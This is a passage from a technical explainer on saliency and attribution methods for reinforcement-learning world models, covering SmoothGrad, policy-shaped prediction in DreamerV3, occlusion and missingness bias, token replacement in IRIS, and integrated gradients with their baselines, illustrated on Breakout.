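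SmoothGrad also does little for saturation. In the two-frame example, noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ brings $m$ below the ceiling in only about 1.3% of samples, so the smoothed gradients are about 0.006 and 0.013, compared with 0.5 and 1 below the ceiling. With 50 samples, there is a slightly more than 50% chance that $m$ stays at the ceiling in all of them and the map stays blank.

The other drawback is the amount of computation. Fifty samples take fifty forward and backward passes, and in a world model each pass may run through a whole sequence of frames. Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) avoid most of the sampling with SmoothDiff, a method introduced in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*. SmoothDiff breaks the average gradient into averages for separate parts of the network, and smooths only the non-linear functions that cause the shattering.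 They report a speedup of more than a hundredfold, which could make smoothing practical for long sequences if the result carries over to recurrent models with random codes.

### Changes that never occur in training

A gradient can be large, stable and correct and still answer a question of little interest. Training shapes a model's response only to the kinds of change that its data contain. Suppose a pixel $x_2$ belongs to the side wall in Breakout and has the value 0.5 in every training frame, and the model predicts

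$$r = x_1 + c\,(x_2 - 0.5)$$

The second term is zero in every training frame, so training does not constrain $c$. If $c$ happens to be 50, the wall pixel has a gradient 50 times that of $x_1$. This gradient correctly measures the model's sensitivity to the wall pixel, even though that pixel never changes.

Pixels that always change together cause a similar problem. If the ball is two pixels wide and both always have the same brightness, then $r = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$ and $r = 10\,x_1 - 9\,x_2$ give identical predictions on all real frames. The gradients are 0.5 and 0.5 for the first model, and 10 and −9 for the second. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* reaches the compatible conclusion that the raw gradient works well when the parts of the input are largely independent, a condition that neighbouring pixels rarely meet.

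Greydanus and colleagues preferred their blurring method for Atari agents, one reason being that the gradient need not point towards a visually meaningful change. But blurring also edits pixels, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) objects that saliency methods for game-playing agents alter the image without altering the game's underlying state, which can produce images on which the network's output may not be well defined. Averaging the gradient over a whole object reduces the influence of individual odd pixels, though a wall that never changes can still have a high average.

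### Policy-shaped prediction

*Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) uses gradient saliency in training a world model. It computes the gradient of the action chosen by DreamerV3's policy, rather than of a prediction made by the world model. This gradient passes through the world model's encoder because the policy takes the latent state as input. The resulting map shows which pixels affect the agent's action, but it can't show what the predicted reward depends on.

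Hutson and colleagues wanted to stop the world model from wasting capacity on the background. DreamerV3 learns partly by reconstructing each frame, and a large background counts for more in that loss than a small robot. To make the problem severe, they created an environment called Reafferent. It is Cheetah Run, a standard task in which a simulated cheetah learns to run, with one of 2,500 grids of random colours placed behind the animal. The previous action and the time elapsed determine which grid appears, so the background is entirely predictable but useless for the task. DreamerV3 learned to reproduce the grids accurately but not the cheetah.

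Their method gives each pixel a weight in the image loss. It adds up the components of the policy's average action to get a single number $a$, and computes the derivative of $a$ with respect to every pixel. A pretrained segmentation model divides the frame into objects, and each pixel receives the average absolute gradient of its object:

$$W_i = \frac{1}{|O(i)|}\sum_{j \in O(i)}\left|\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

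Here $O(i)$ is the set of pixels in the same object as pixel $i$. Before averaging, the method cuts off the most extreme 1% of gradients. Afterwards it rescales the weights to an average of 1 and mixes them with a uniform weight in a ratio of nine to one, so that no part of the frame drops out of training. Because the method adds up the action's components, a pixel that raises one component and lowers another by the same amount gets a gradient of zero.

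A second part of the method, the adversarial action head, predicts the agent's previous action from the encoder's output. Training pushes the encoder to make this prediction impossible, because the world model already receives the action directly and encoding it again from the image would waste capacity.

Hutson and colleagues trained every version three times with different random seeds. These are the Cheetah Run scores, as means and standard deviations:

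| Gradient used as weight | Averaged by object | Adversarial head | Unaltered | Reafferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DreamerV3) | No | No | 521.1 ± 136.3 | 158.4 ± 45.7 |
| Policy | No | No | 418.2 ± 53.1 | 379.0 ± 46.8 |
| Value | No | No | 381.7 ± 64.9 | 445.7 ± 126.9 |
| None | No | Yes | 674.2 ± 50.7 | 324.4 ± 2.3 |
| Policy | No | Yes | 742.1 ± 79.7 | 188.4 ± 9.4 |
| Policy | Yes | No | 653.9 ± 44.2 | 231.2 ± 58.6 |
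| Policy (full method) | Yes | Yes | 712.3 ± 32.3 | 383.1 ± 23.8 |

Weighting by the raw policy gradient more than doubled the score in the distracting environment, and the increase was much larger than the spread between runs. The gradient is noisy, but it evidently carries useful information about which pixels matter to the agent. In the unaltered environment, the score fell from 521 to 418, but the unweighted runs varied so much that the drop could be due to chance.

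The other rows are hard to reconcile. In the distracting environment, averaging by object raised the score from 188 to 383 with the adversarial head, but lowered it from 379 to 231 without it. The adversarial head scored 324 without gradient weights, and adding the raw policy gradient reduced its score to 188. Hutson and colleagues conclude that averaging by object is critical to good performance in both environments. The table supports this only for versions with the adversarial head, and three runs per version are too few to explain why the parts interact this way.

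They attribute the low unaltered scores to the wall-pixel problem. When the background never changes, training doesn't make the policy robust to changes in it, so the gradient there may be large, and the world model devotes capacity to background that doesn't matter. This fits the two raw-gradient rows but doesn't explain why adding the adversarial head alone, without averaging by object, raised the score from 418 to 742.

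The results elsewhere were mixed. On Hopper Stand, a harder task with a one-legged robot, the full method scored 128.5 ± 215.7 in the Reafferent environment because only one run in three succeeded. DreamerV3 scored 4.6. DrQv2, an agent without a world model, outscored the full method on both tasks in that environment, with 565.1 on Cheetah Run and 210.3 on Hopper Stand.

Computing the gradient also slowed training. Training ran at 19.0 frames per second without any of the additions and 17.1 with the adversarial head. Adding the policy gradient cut this to 5.9, and segmentation to 5.0. Much of the slowdown was avoidable, since the software computed gradients for all 64 steps of each sequence when it needed only the current one. SmoothGrad would have multiplied the computation again, and Hutson and colleagues ruled it out as infeasible during training.

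Later work on the same problem has mostly found the important pixels by other means. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) also weights a world model's image loss, but it sets the weights by covering patches of the image and measuring how much a controller's action changes. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) gives DreamerV3 a learned mask that filters each frame before it is encoded. The mask has to keep enough of the image to predict the agent's action, and the model reconstructs only the filtered image.

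*StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) trains an attention module to find the parts of the image that the agent controls or that change predictably. In one test, a shape jumped to a random position at every step, so its position was useless for predicting the next frame. DreamerV3's latent state still recorded the position almost perfectly, while StarWM's discarded most of that information. The paper compares StarWM with DreamerV3 and three other designs, but not with policy-shaped prediction, so it is unknown whether learned attention works better than gradient weights.

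Researchers still use gradients for policies and value functions. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps only the pixels with the largest value gradients and uses the masked images to train an agent's encoder. *STAR* measures what share of a robot policy's gradient falls on the object the robot must handle. This share is easier to compare between models than a saliency map, but it is higher for maps that match a person's idea of what should matter.

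## Occlusion

Occlusion measures how much the target changes when part of the input disappears. It needs no derivatives and works on any model that an analyst can run twice. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the untouched frames and record the target, $y(x)$.
2. Replace the pixels in one patch $P$ with a fill value $v$, such as black or grey.
3. Run the model again with the same actions and the same random draws.
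4. Subtract the new target from the old one. The difference is the patch's attribution.
5. Move the patch and repeat until it has covered the whole frame.

As a formula:

$$A_P = y(x) - y(\tilde{x}_P), \qquad \tilde{x}_P = (1 - M_P)\odot x + M_P \odot v$$

The mask $M_P$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A positive attribution means that hiding the patch lowered the target.

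The patch size is the width of the patch, and the stride is how far it moves between runs of the model. Each position needs its own run. On a 64 × 64 frame, an 8-pixel patch has 64 positions with a stride of 8 and 225 overlapping positions with a stride of 4. A patch smaller than the ball may leave enough of it visible for the prediction to stay the same, while a large patch may hide the ball and the paddle together.

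Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced the method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to test whether an image classifier recognised an object or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most likely label became "tennis ball". The resulting map also depended on which quantity was measured. In a photograph of a car, one of the network's inner features responded most to the text on the car, but the predicted class depended most on the wheel.

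Greydanus and colleagues applied occlusion to game-playing agents, using a blur instead of a grey square. They moved a soft-edged mask with a standard deviation of 5 pixels across 80 × 80 frames in steps of 5 pixels. To check the maps, they trained agents to imitate an expert player and added a few pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's most likely move. A control group saw random values there. The two groups played indistinguishably, but in all three games the maps clearly separated the agents that used the hint from those that did not. This is good evidence that occlusion can find a strong cue that appears nowhere else in the image. It is weaker evidence for cues that the model could also get from another part of the input.

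*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adapted the same blur to explain an inner layer of an agent instead of its output. *R2-Dreamer* applied the blur to Dreamer-type agents on a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target a third of the usual size. The map for the paper's own agent was concentrated on the target, while the other agents' maps were more diffuse. These maps explain policies rather than world-model predictions, and the comparison was made by eye on two examples.

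### What to hide in a sequence

A world model receives several frames, so the analyst has to decide when to hide something as well as where.

| Hidden part | What the attribution measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A patch in one frame | The effect of one place at one moment | Other frames may show the same thing |
| The same patch in all frames | The effect of one part of the screen | A moving object is behind the patch only some of the time |
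| An object along its track | The effect of the object | The moving cover can reveal where the object is |
| A whole frame | The effect of one observation | A blank frame is unlike the training data |
| A latent token | The effect of one piece of the model's internal description | The token may not match a single area of the image |

Hiding an object in every frame as it moves is usually the closest match to a question such as "does the predicted reward depend on the ball?" *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, 2022) develops this variant for video classifiers, because a fixed patch covers different objects in different frames when things move. The method places a grid of points on the first frame and moves each point with the optical flow, an estimate of how every part of the image shifts between frames.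 A rectangle around each point then forms a curved tube through the video. The method merges tubes that move in similar ways, so one mask can cover a whole person.

In Breakout, a black square placed over the ball hides it completely because the background is also black. On a textured background, the square would be visible, so if it followed the ball, the model could still use it to locate the ball exactly. The analyst can avoid this by covering the whole strip through which the ball travels, but this hides more of the scene.

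Uchiyama and colleagues also offer a shortcut that avoids running the model for every mask. They multiply the gradient at each pixel by the change the mask would make there, and add up the results. The shortcut is accurate only when the change is small, and it brings back the gradient's saturation problem. In the two-frame example, where both gradients are zero, it would give zero for every mask.

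In a recurrent state-space model, an analyst can occlude a whole frame without choosing a fill value. At the hidden time step, the analyst draws the latent code from the prior instead of the posterior, so the model continues from its own prediction. Zollicoffer and colleagues use this substitution to protect agents from corrupted images. When a frame looks too damaged, the agent ignores it and relies on the predicted state.

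Removing a frame is neater than blanking it, but the models may not handle gaps well. *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Becker and Neumann, 2022) shows that recurrent state-space models overestimate how random the environment is, and that agents using them do worse than they could when observations are missing or objects are covered. The overestimate arises because a later frame can't correct the model's view of an earlier one. In the paper's illustration, someone says that a box contains a hamster, and a cat jumps out. A model that can't revise its first belief has to learn that hamsters sometimes turn into cats. The paper's alternative model uses Kalman updates, a standard way of combining a prediction with a new measurement, and can skip the update when a frame is missing. In an ordinary recurrent state-space model, a high attribution for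 a missing frame may partly reflect the model's difficulty with gaps as well as the frame's content.

### Redundancy

In the two-frame example, $m = 0.5\,x_1 + x_2$ and the predicted reward is $r = \min(1, m)$, with both frames equal to 1. With a fill value of 0, occlusion gives:

| Hidden | $m$ | Predicted reward | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 1 | – |
| Frame 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
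| Frame 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Occlusion does better than the gradient here because it detects frame 2. But it gives frame 1 a score of zero, even though frame 1 supplies all of the remaining prediction when frame 2 is hidden. The two separate attributions add up to 0.5, while hiding both frames lowers the prediction by 1. The missing 0.5 can't be assigned to either frame alone because the frames are partly redundant.

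The result also depends on the fill value. If the analyst fills with 0.5 instead of 0, hiding frame 1 leaves $m$ at 1.25 and hiding frame 2 leaves it at 1. Both attributions are then zero, and hiding the two frames together lowers the output by only 0.25.

A low score therefore means that the model can make the prediction without this input as long as it has the others, though it may still use the input. Hiding inputs together as well as separately distinguishes redundant inputs from unused ones. For the Breakout ball, this means hiding it in the last frame, then in the last two, and so on, until the prediction changes. Some methods average the effect over many combinations of hidden inputs.

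Memory can fill the gap in the same way, as it probably did for the ball in the Pong maps of Greydanus and colleagues. They also disturbed the memory itself by shrinking its values by 1%. The policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, in both Pong and Breakout. They caution that an agent may be more sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

Models differ greatly in how long their predictions retain a hidden object. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, measured this in V-JEPA 2, a joint-embedding model for video. They rendered pairs of clips that were identical until a moving ball either continued or vanished. They then hid the strip containing the ball's path and checked whether the model's prediction for the hidden area was closer to the version with the ball or the version without it. In one of the three model sizes, the prediction was closer to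 the version with the ball in 92% of scenes at the first step, but in 0% at the next step, 0.27 seconds later. The prediction still contained a trace of the ball, but it was too weak to change the result. Predictions retained a stationary ball for longer, with the figure averaging 41% from about half a second onwards.

For such a model, covering a moving ball for one step may have little effect, while covering it for three steps may remove the ball from the prediction almost entirely. A saliency map made by covering only one step at a time would then understate how much the prediction depends on the ball.

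How much of the surroundings is visible also matters. When Xie and Alanwar hid the area ahead of the ball in every frame, and a random 90% of everything else, the same model kept the ball for 1.1 seconds. They suggest that the model normally fills a gap from neighbouring patches at the same instant, and so relies less on earlier frames, though their experiments don't isolate this as the cause. If they are right, an attribution from a run with one hidden patch can't be carried over to a run with many.

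### Replacing tokens in IRIS

In a study of IRIS, Zhang used a form of occlusion that replaces tokens instead of pixels. Zhang replaced each of the 16 tokens in three ways: with a vector of zeros, with the mean vector, and with a random entry from the model's vocabulary of 512 codes. The attribution was the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the replacement.

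In Breakout, the score and brick token ranked first under all three replacements, with a divergence above 1.0. The rankings of all 16 tokens also agreed closely. Their correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.93 between zeros and the mean and above 0.99 between zeros and random codes.

Zhang also correlated each token's effect with its distance from the ball. The correlation was about 0.56 in Breakout and 0.13 in Pong, so distance accounts for roughly 31% of the variation in Breakout and 2% in Pong. Zhang suggests that information is less tied to location in simpler scenes. Taken literally, though, a positive correlation means that tokens farther from the ball tended to have larger effects. That would fit the dominance of the score and brick token, which is usually far from the ball, and it doesn't support the idea that the model concentrates on the ball's surroundings.

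The measure may be biased towards some tokens, because it also counts changes that don't affect the game. Much of the score and brick region stays the same between frames, so a model could predict it largely by copying. Damaging the token would then corrupt the copy and produce a large divergence, even if the predicted reward stayed the same. Repeating the experiment with the predicted reward as the target would settle whether the measure has this bias.

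The agreement between replacements shows that the ranking isn't an artifact of one fill value. The ranking could still be unfaithful, because all three replacements could disturb the model in the same way. Suppose a model predicts the reward from the ball, but only if the side wall has its usual brightness of 0.5, as it does in every training frame. Filling the wall with black, white or random noise would reduce the predicted reward to zero. In all three maps, the wall would appear as important as the ball, although it never explains why the model predicts a reward in one real frame and not in another.

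A stricter test would be to replace a token with one from the same position in another real frame. Zhang's random codes came from the whole vocabulary, so a piece of paddle could end up among the bricks. If the score token still ranked first when it changed only from one plausible score to another, that would be much stronger evidence that its content matters.

### Off-distribution inputs

The wall example shows the general weakness of occlusion. The model has to predict from an image unlike anything in its training data, so the change in its prediction reflects both the lost information and its reaction to the fill. Greydanus and colleagues note that a grey square adds colour and edges, which might make a classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. In Breakout, a small grey square on the black background looks much like a ball.

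Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the problem in image classifiers and named it missingness bias. They blacked out 16 × 16 patches in photographs and had ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classify the results. The network labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were removed. The predictions often changed even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was covered, the predicted labels were largely unrelated to the original.

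The bias also affected the explanations. Jain and colleagues tested LIME with eight fill colours. LIME hides random sets of regions and estimates each region's effect from the results. For ResNet-50, the most important regions under one colour matched those under another little more than random choices would.

The results were much better with vision transformers, which process an image as a set of tokens and can drop the tokens for a hidden region, so they need no fill value. Their predictions stayed the same, or at least sensible, with large parts of the image missing. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) found the same contrast. Vision transformers classified partly hidden images correctly when the hidden tokens were dropped, while ResNet-50 chose plausible but wrong categories. Because a dropped token has no colour, the LIME maps for vision transformers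 were always identical across the eight fill colours. That agreement follows from the design, which is another reason not to treat agreement between fill values as proof of faithfulness.

These experiments hid much more of the input than ordinary occlusion does. An 8 × 8 patch covers under 2% of a 64 × 64 frame. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) report in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is hidden. Hiding single patches is therefore safer than hiding whole frames or long tracks, unless the patch looks like an object in the game.

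Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by hiding random parts of many images and comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after. In their example, a network that detects brain tumours predicts "healthy" more often when parts of the image are hidden, even if the tumour remains visible.

A similar check works for a predicted reward. If a model made the best possible prediction from whatever remained visible, hiding random patches would raise the predicted reward in some frames and lower it in others, but the average over many frames would stay the same. If the average instead rises from 0.05 on untouched frames to 0.09 with random grey patches, the extra 0.04 comes from the way the model reacts to grey, not from the loss of the information in the hidden patches.

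A world model's surprise is also a warning sign for individual frames, because it rises when inputs are disturbed. Zollicoffer and colleagues included covered images among the disturbances they tested. An analyst can record the surprise for every occluded frame and distrust attributions where it jumps. However, removing a ball in mid-flight also raises surprise, even if the resulting frame looks normal.

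A second measure from the same paper, the model's error in reconstructing the frame after its memory is reset, helps separate the two cases. The reset removes expectations from earlier frames, so a large error suggests that the frame itself looks strange. Covering the ball with a grey square should raise both the surprise and this error, while covering it with black should raise only the surprise, since Breakout screens without a ball do occur.

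### Choosing a better fill

Blurring avoids the hard edges that a grey square adds, and Greydanus and colleagues describe it as adding uncertainty about where things are. Blurring works well for small objects such as the ball, which it almost erases. But it has no effect on an area of uniform colour, so the inside of a large object gets no attribution, however much the model depends on it. The empty space ahead of the ball gets none either, even though adding a brick there would change the predicted bounce.

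Another option is to draw the fill at random. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early variant that replaced the grey square with random pixel values. Uchiyama and colleagues draw the values from a distribution fitted to the surrounding patches, and average the model's output over several draws. The fill then resembles its surroundings, but it's still noise and not a plausible piece of the scene.

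Inpainting uses a second network to fill the occluded region with plausible content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) added inpainting to both occlusion and LIME and left the rest of each method unchanged. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tried a newer inpainting network with LIME on a photograph of a band-aid. The gradient suggested that the band-aid affected the prediction, and LIME ranked it first with the newer network but not with grey fill or the older inpainting method. This example shows that the choice of inpainter can determine what the map highlights, but one example can't show that the newer network is generally better. An inpainter trained on photographs may also produce implausible fills for video game frames.

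A deeper problem with realistic fills is that better ones restore more of the hidden content. *Explaining by Removing* recommends averaging the model's output over the plausible values of the hidden part, given everything that remains visible. This keeps the inputs realistic and measures the information that only the hidden part provides. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) also argues for altered inputs that stay within the training distribution. But if the two frames in the earlier example always had the same brightness, a perfect inpainter would replace a hidden 1 in either frame with another 1, and both attributions would be zero. A fill of 0 is less realistic, but it reveals that the prediction depends on frame 2.

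Researchers can also train the model to handle missing patches instead of improving the fill. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches removed, which greatly reduced the bias. Some world models already receive this kind of training. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2026) describes one trained to predict the next frame with random blocks of the earlier frames hidden throughout the clip. Occlusion gives such a model inputs like those it was trained on, at least when the hidden patches follow the same patterns. For other models, retraining takes a lot of compute, and the resulting map explains the retrained model instead of the original.

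Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper correction called MCal, which leaves the model unchanged. It takes the raw class scores $z$ that the model produces for a partly hidden input, and adjusts them with a small linear layer:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The method fits $W$ and $b$ so that the adjusted scores reproduce the model's prediction for the original input, ideally with a separate fit for each fraction of the input that is hidden. On medical images, text and tables, it often matched or outperformed retraining the model and changing its architecture.

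The correction helps less when the target is a single number, because it then only multiplies every occluded prediction by one constant and adds another. The ranking of the patches stays the same as long as the multiplier is positive. MCal can do more with a reward head that outputs a distribution over 255 bins, since it can shift probability between bins. But $W$ and $b$ would then contain 65,280 numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many classes and few examples.

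In a game as simple as Breakout, an analyst can avoid most of these problems by choosing a separate edit for each object. Painting the ball black produces a screen that the model has seen before, between one ball and the next. The score digits are always on screen, so it is better to replace them with digits from another frame than to paint them black. The paddle is also always present, so moving it is more realistic than erasing it. If the predicted reward falls when the ball disappears but stays the same when the digits change, the model probably depends on the ball. If neither edit changes the prediction, the analyst can make both together and in earlier frames, since either cue may be enough for the prediction on its own.

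## Integrated gradients

In the two-frame example, where the predicted reward is at its ceiling, gradient saliency gave both frames a score of zero and occlusion gave zero to the older one. But the model would predict no reward if both frames were black, so the two frames must share the credit. Integrated gradients divides all of it between them. It gradually changes a reference input, called the baseline, into the actual input and adds up the gradients along the way, including those from the stretch where the prediction is still rising.

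Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of pixel $i$ as

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $y$ is the target, $x$ is the real input and $x'$ is the baseline. The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. With a black baseline, $\alpha = 0.3$ gives every frame at 30% of its brightness. The integral is the pixel's average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input, and the factor in front is the pixel's real value minus its baseline value.

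The formula also works for a sequence of frames, since $x$ can hold the pixels of every frame. *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019) used it this way on a network model of the retina, giving each pixel of a movie a separate attribution for each time delay.

In the two-frame example, a black baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the real input is $(1, 1)$. At point $\alpha$ both frames equal $\alpha$, so $m = 1.5\,\alpha$, which reaches the ceiling at $\alpha = 2/3$. Up to there the gradients are 0.5 and 1, and after it they are zero:

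$$A_1 = 1 \times 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad A_2 = 1 \times 1 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The attributions add up to 1, the whole predicted reward.

### Why the attributions add up

This total is no accident. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the target at point $\alpha$ on the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the sum of the pixels' gradients, each multiplied by the distance that pixel travels. The fundamental theorem of calculus says that integrating a rate of change gives the total change:

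$$y(x) - y(x') = g(1) - g(0) = \int_0^1 \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \sum_i A_i$$

This property is called completeness. It requires the target to be continuous and to have a gradient almost everywhere. Networks built from rectifiers and sigmoids meet this requirement, but a model that samples a discrete code does not.

Completeness also connects integrated gradients to occlusion. If the baseline is the real frame with one patch painted black, only the pixels in that patch differ from the baseline, so only they can have nonzero attributions, and these sum to the patch's occlusion score. Integrated gradients can therefore divide an occlusion score among the pixels of a patch, but the attributions depend on the fill value as much as the score does.

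The guarantee covers only the total. A map that gave all the credit to one pixel in the corner would add up correctly too.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients with axioms because they could not think of an experimental test that would show whether a bad score came from the attribution method, the model or the unnatural images that the test created.

The sensitivity axiom requires that if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and get different predictions, that feature must get a non-zero score. The gradient violates this axiom where the prediction has levelled off at its ceiling. Completeness ensures that integrated gradients satisfies it, since the whole difference in prediction has to go to the only feature that changed. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any input that the function doesn't depend on.

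The other main axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they are built. Gradients satisfy it because they depend only on the function. DeepLIFT, which replaces gradients with differences from a reference at each layer, violates it. The paper gives an example of two small networks that compute the same function but receive different DeepLIFT scores.

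These axioms don't single out one method, because integrating gradients along a curved path satisfies them too. The paper argues for the straight line by symmetry, which requires that two features get equal credit if they play interchangeable roles and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods.

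Integrated gradients can satisfy its axioms and still give results that many people would find odd. Suppose a model predicts $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ stands for the ball and $x_2$ for the brick it is about to hit. The baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(1, 3)$. Because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the line from baseline to input, integrated gradients gives the ball a score of 1 and the brick 0, although the prediction depends on both. Occlusion gives each a score of 1, because removing either one eliminates the prediction. Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, give each a score of 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this function and call the choice between their result and the Shapley result somewhat subjective.

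### Computing the sum

Software replaces the integral with a sum over $n$ points:

$$A_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x' + \alpha_k(x - x')}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{k - 0.5}{n}$$

This version uses the midpoint of each interval, while the original paper uses the end. In the two-frame example, 33 of the 50 midpoints lie below the ceiling, so the attributions are 0.33 and 0.66. Their total of 0.99 is 1% short.

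Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with $y(x) - y(x')$ and adding steps if the two disagree. This check catches serious failures. For example, if a prediction rose only in the first 0.5% of the path, all 50 midpoints would fall on the flat part, so the map would be blank and the attributions would add up to 0 instead of 1. Passing the check only means that the sum approximates the integral well.

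Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole sequence, so 50 steps use about as much compute as SmoothGrad with 50 samples. Explaining 45 predicted rewards separately, at 50 steps each, would take 2,250 backward passes.

### The baseline decides which question is answered

The same two frames and the same model give very different attributions from different baselines:

| Baseline | Prediction at the baseline | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Total |
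|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows are correct. The first row explains why the model predicts a reward of 1 instead of the 0 it would predict from two black frames. The third row holds frame 1 fixed and measures what frame 2 added. Frame 1 gets zero in that row, however the model uses it, because it is the same in the input and the baseline.

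*FlyHack* (2026) shows how much the accuracy of these estimates can depend on whether the baseline matches the question. The paper studies a model of the fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of real nerve connections. It measures the true effect of replacing individual connections with their average value, then compares these effects with estimates from a one-step version of integrated gradients, which multiplies the gradient by the connection's difference from a baseline. The rank correlation with the true effects was 0.87 when the baseline was the average value and 0.13 when it was zero.

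A classifier often has a natural baseline, such as an image that shows none of the classes, but a model that predicts how a system evolves does not. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations, and used the equations to work out what the attributions would be if the network had learned the physics exactly. They needed separate reference attributions for methods with a built-in baseline and methods with a chosen one, and concluded that the methods measure different things rather than approximating one true explanation. The network's attributions could be furthest from the reference where its forecasts were best, so an accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a physically sensible map.

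### Baselines for a sequence of observations

| Baseline | Question it answers in Breakout | What scores zero |
|---|---|---|
| Black frames | Why is the predicted reward higher than for an empty screen? | Everything black, including gaps in the wall |
| Mean frame | Why is it higher than for the average screen? | Pixels at their average value |
| Blurred frames | What does the fine detail add? | The inside of areas with one colour |
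| Previous frame repeated | What did the newest frame add? | Everything that did not move or change |
| Clips drawn from the data | Why is it higher than the average prediction? | Pixels that are the same in every clip |
| Mean embedding | What does each patch add to an average patch? | Patches whose internal description is average |

The usual baseline is a black image. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021), for example, used one with 50 steps on video. As with gradient times input, a black pixel then scores zero however steep the gradient, because $x_i - x'_i = 0$. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show this with a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts get no credit for the label "killer whale". They also describe a hypothetical medical model in which a blood sugar level of 0, which would be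 fatal, gets no credit for a prediction of high risk because the baseline is also 0.

The same problem occurs with a gap in the wall in Breakout. If the model predicts no reward because the ball is about to pass through the gap, the gap still gets zero attribution because it is black. A baseline with a complete wall could give it a nonzero attribution.

A black baseline can also make a pixel's attribution too large. In the earlier model $r = x_1 + 50\,(x_2 - 0.5)$, the wall pixel $x_2$ is always 0.5 in training. With a black baseline, the wall pixel gets an attribution of $0.5 \times 50 = 25$, while a fully bright $x_1$ gets 1. These correctly sum to 26, the difference between the model's prediction of 1 for this frame and −25 for a black screen, but the prediction for a black screen is not of interest. If the baseline is the mean frame or a frame from the data, the wall pixel already has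 its usual value and gets an attribution of zero.

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, found that the mean frame was a better baseline than black for robot control policies, because black left artifacts in the maps. They judged this by eye, and still preferred occlusion to integrated gradients. An average suits their setup because the cameras filmed a fixed scene. In Breakout, the mean frame would contain faint traces of the ball everywhere it has been, along with partly faded bricks. The mean may work better for a weather forecasting model. According to Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, a positive score marks an input that raises the forecast above its baseline value, so with average weather as the baseline, the map would show which inputs make a day's forecast wetter than usual.

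A blurred baseline favours fine detail, as Sturmfels and colleagues point out, so it suits the small ball but not the wide wall. A blurred fill in occlusion has the same bias.

For sequences only, the baseline can also be a repeat of the previous frame. The input then differs from the baseline only where something moved or changed, so the map isolates what is new. In the two-frame example, the second frame is the same as the first, so the baseline would be $(1, 1)$, identical to the input, and every score would be zero. *MoCKEFA* (2026) fills in missing video frames this way and reports that the results are more intuitive than with other fills, though it uses Shapley values instead of integrated gradients.

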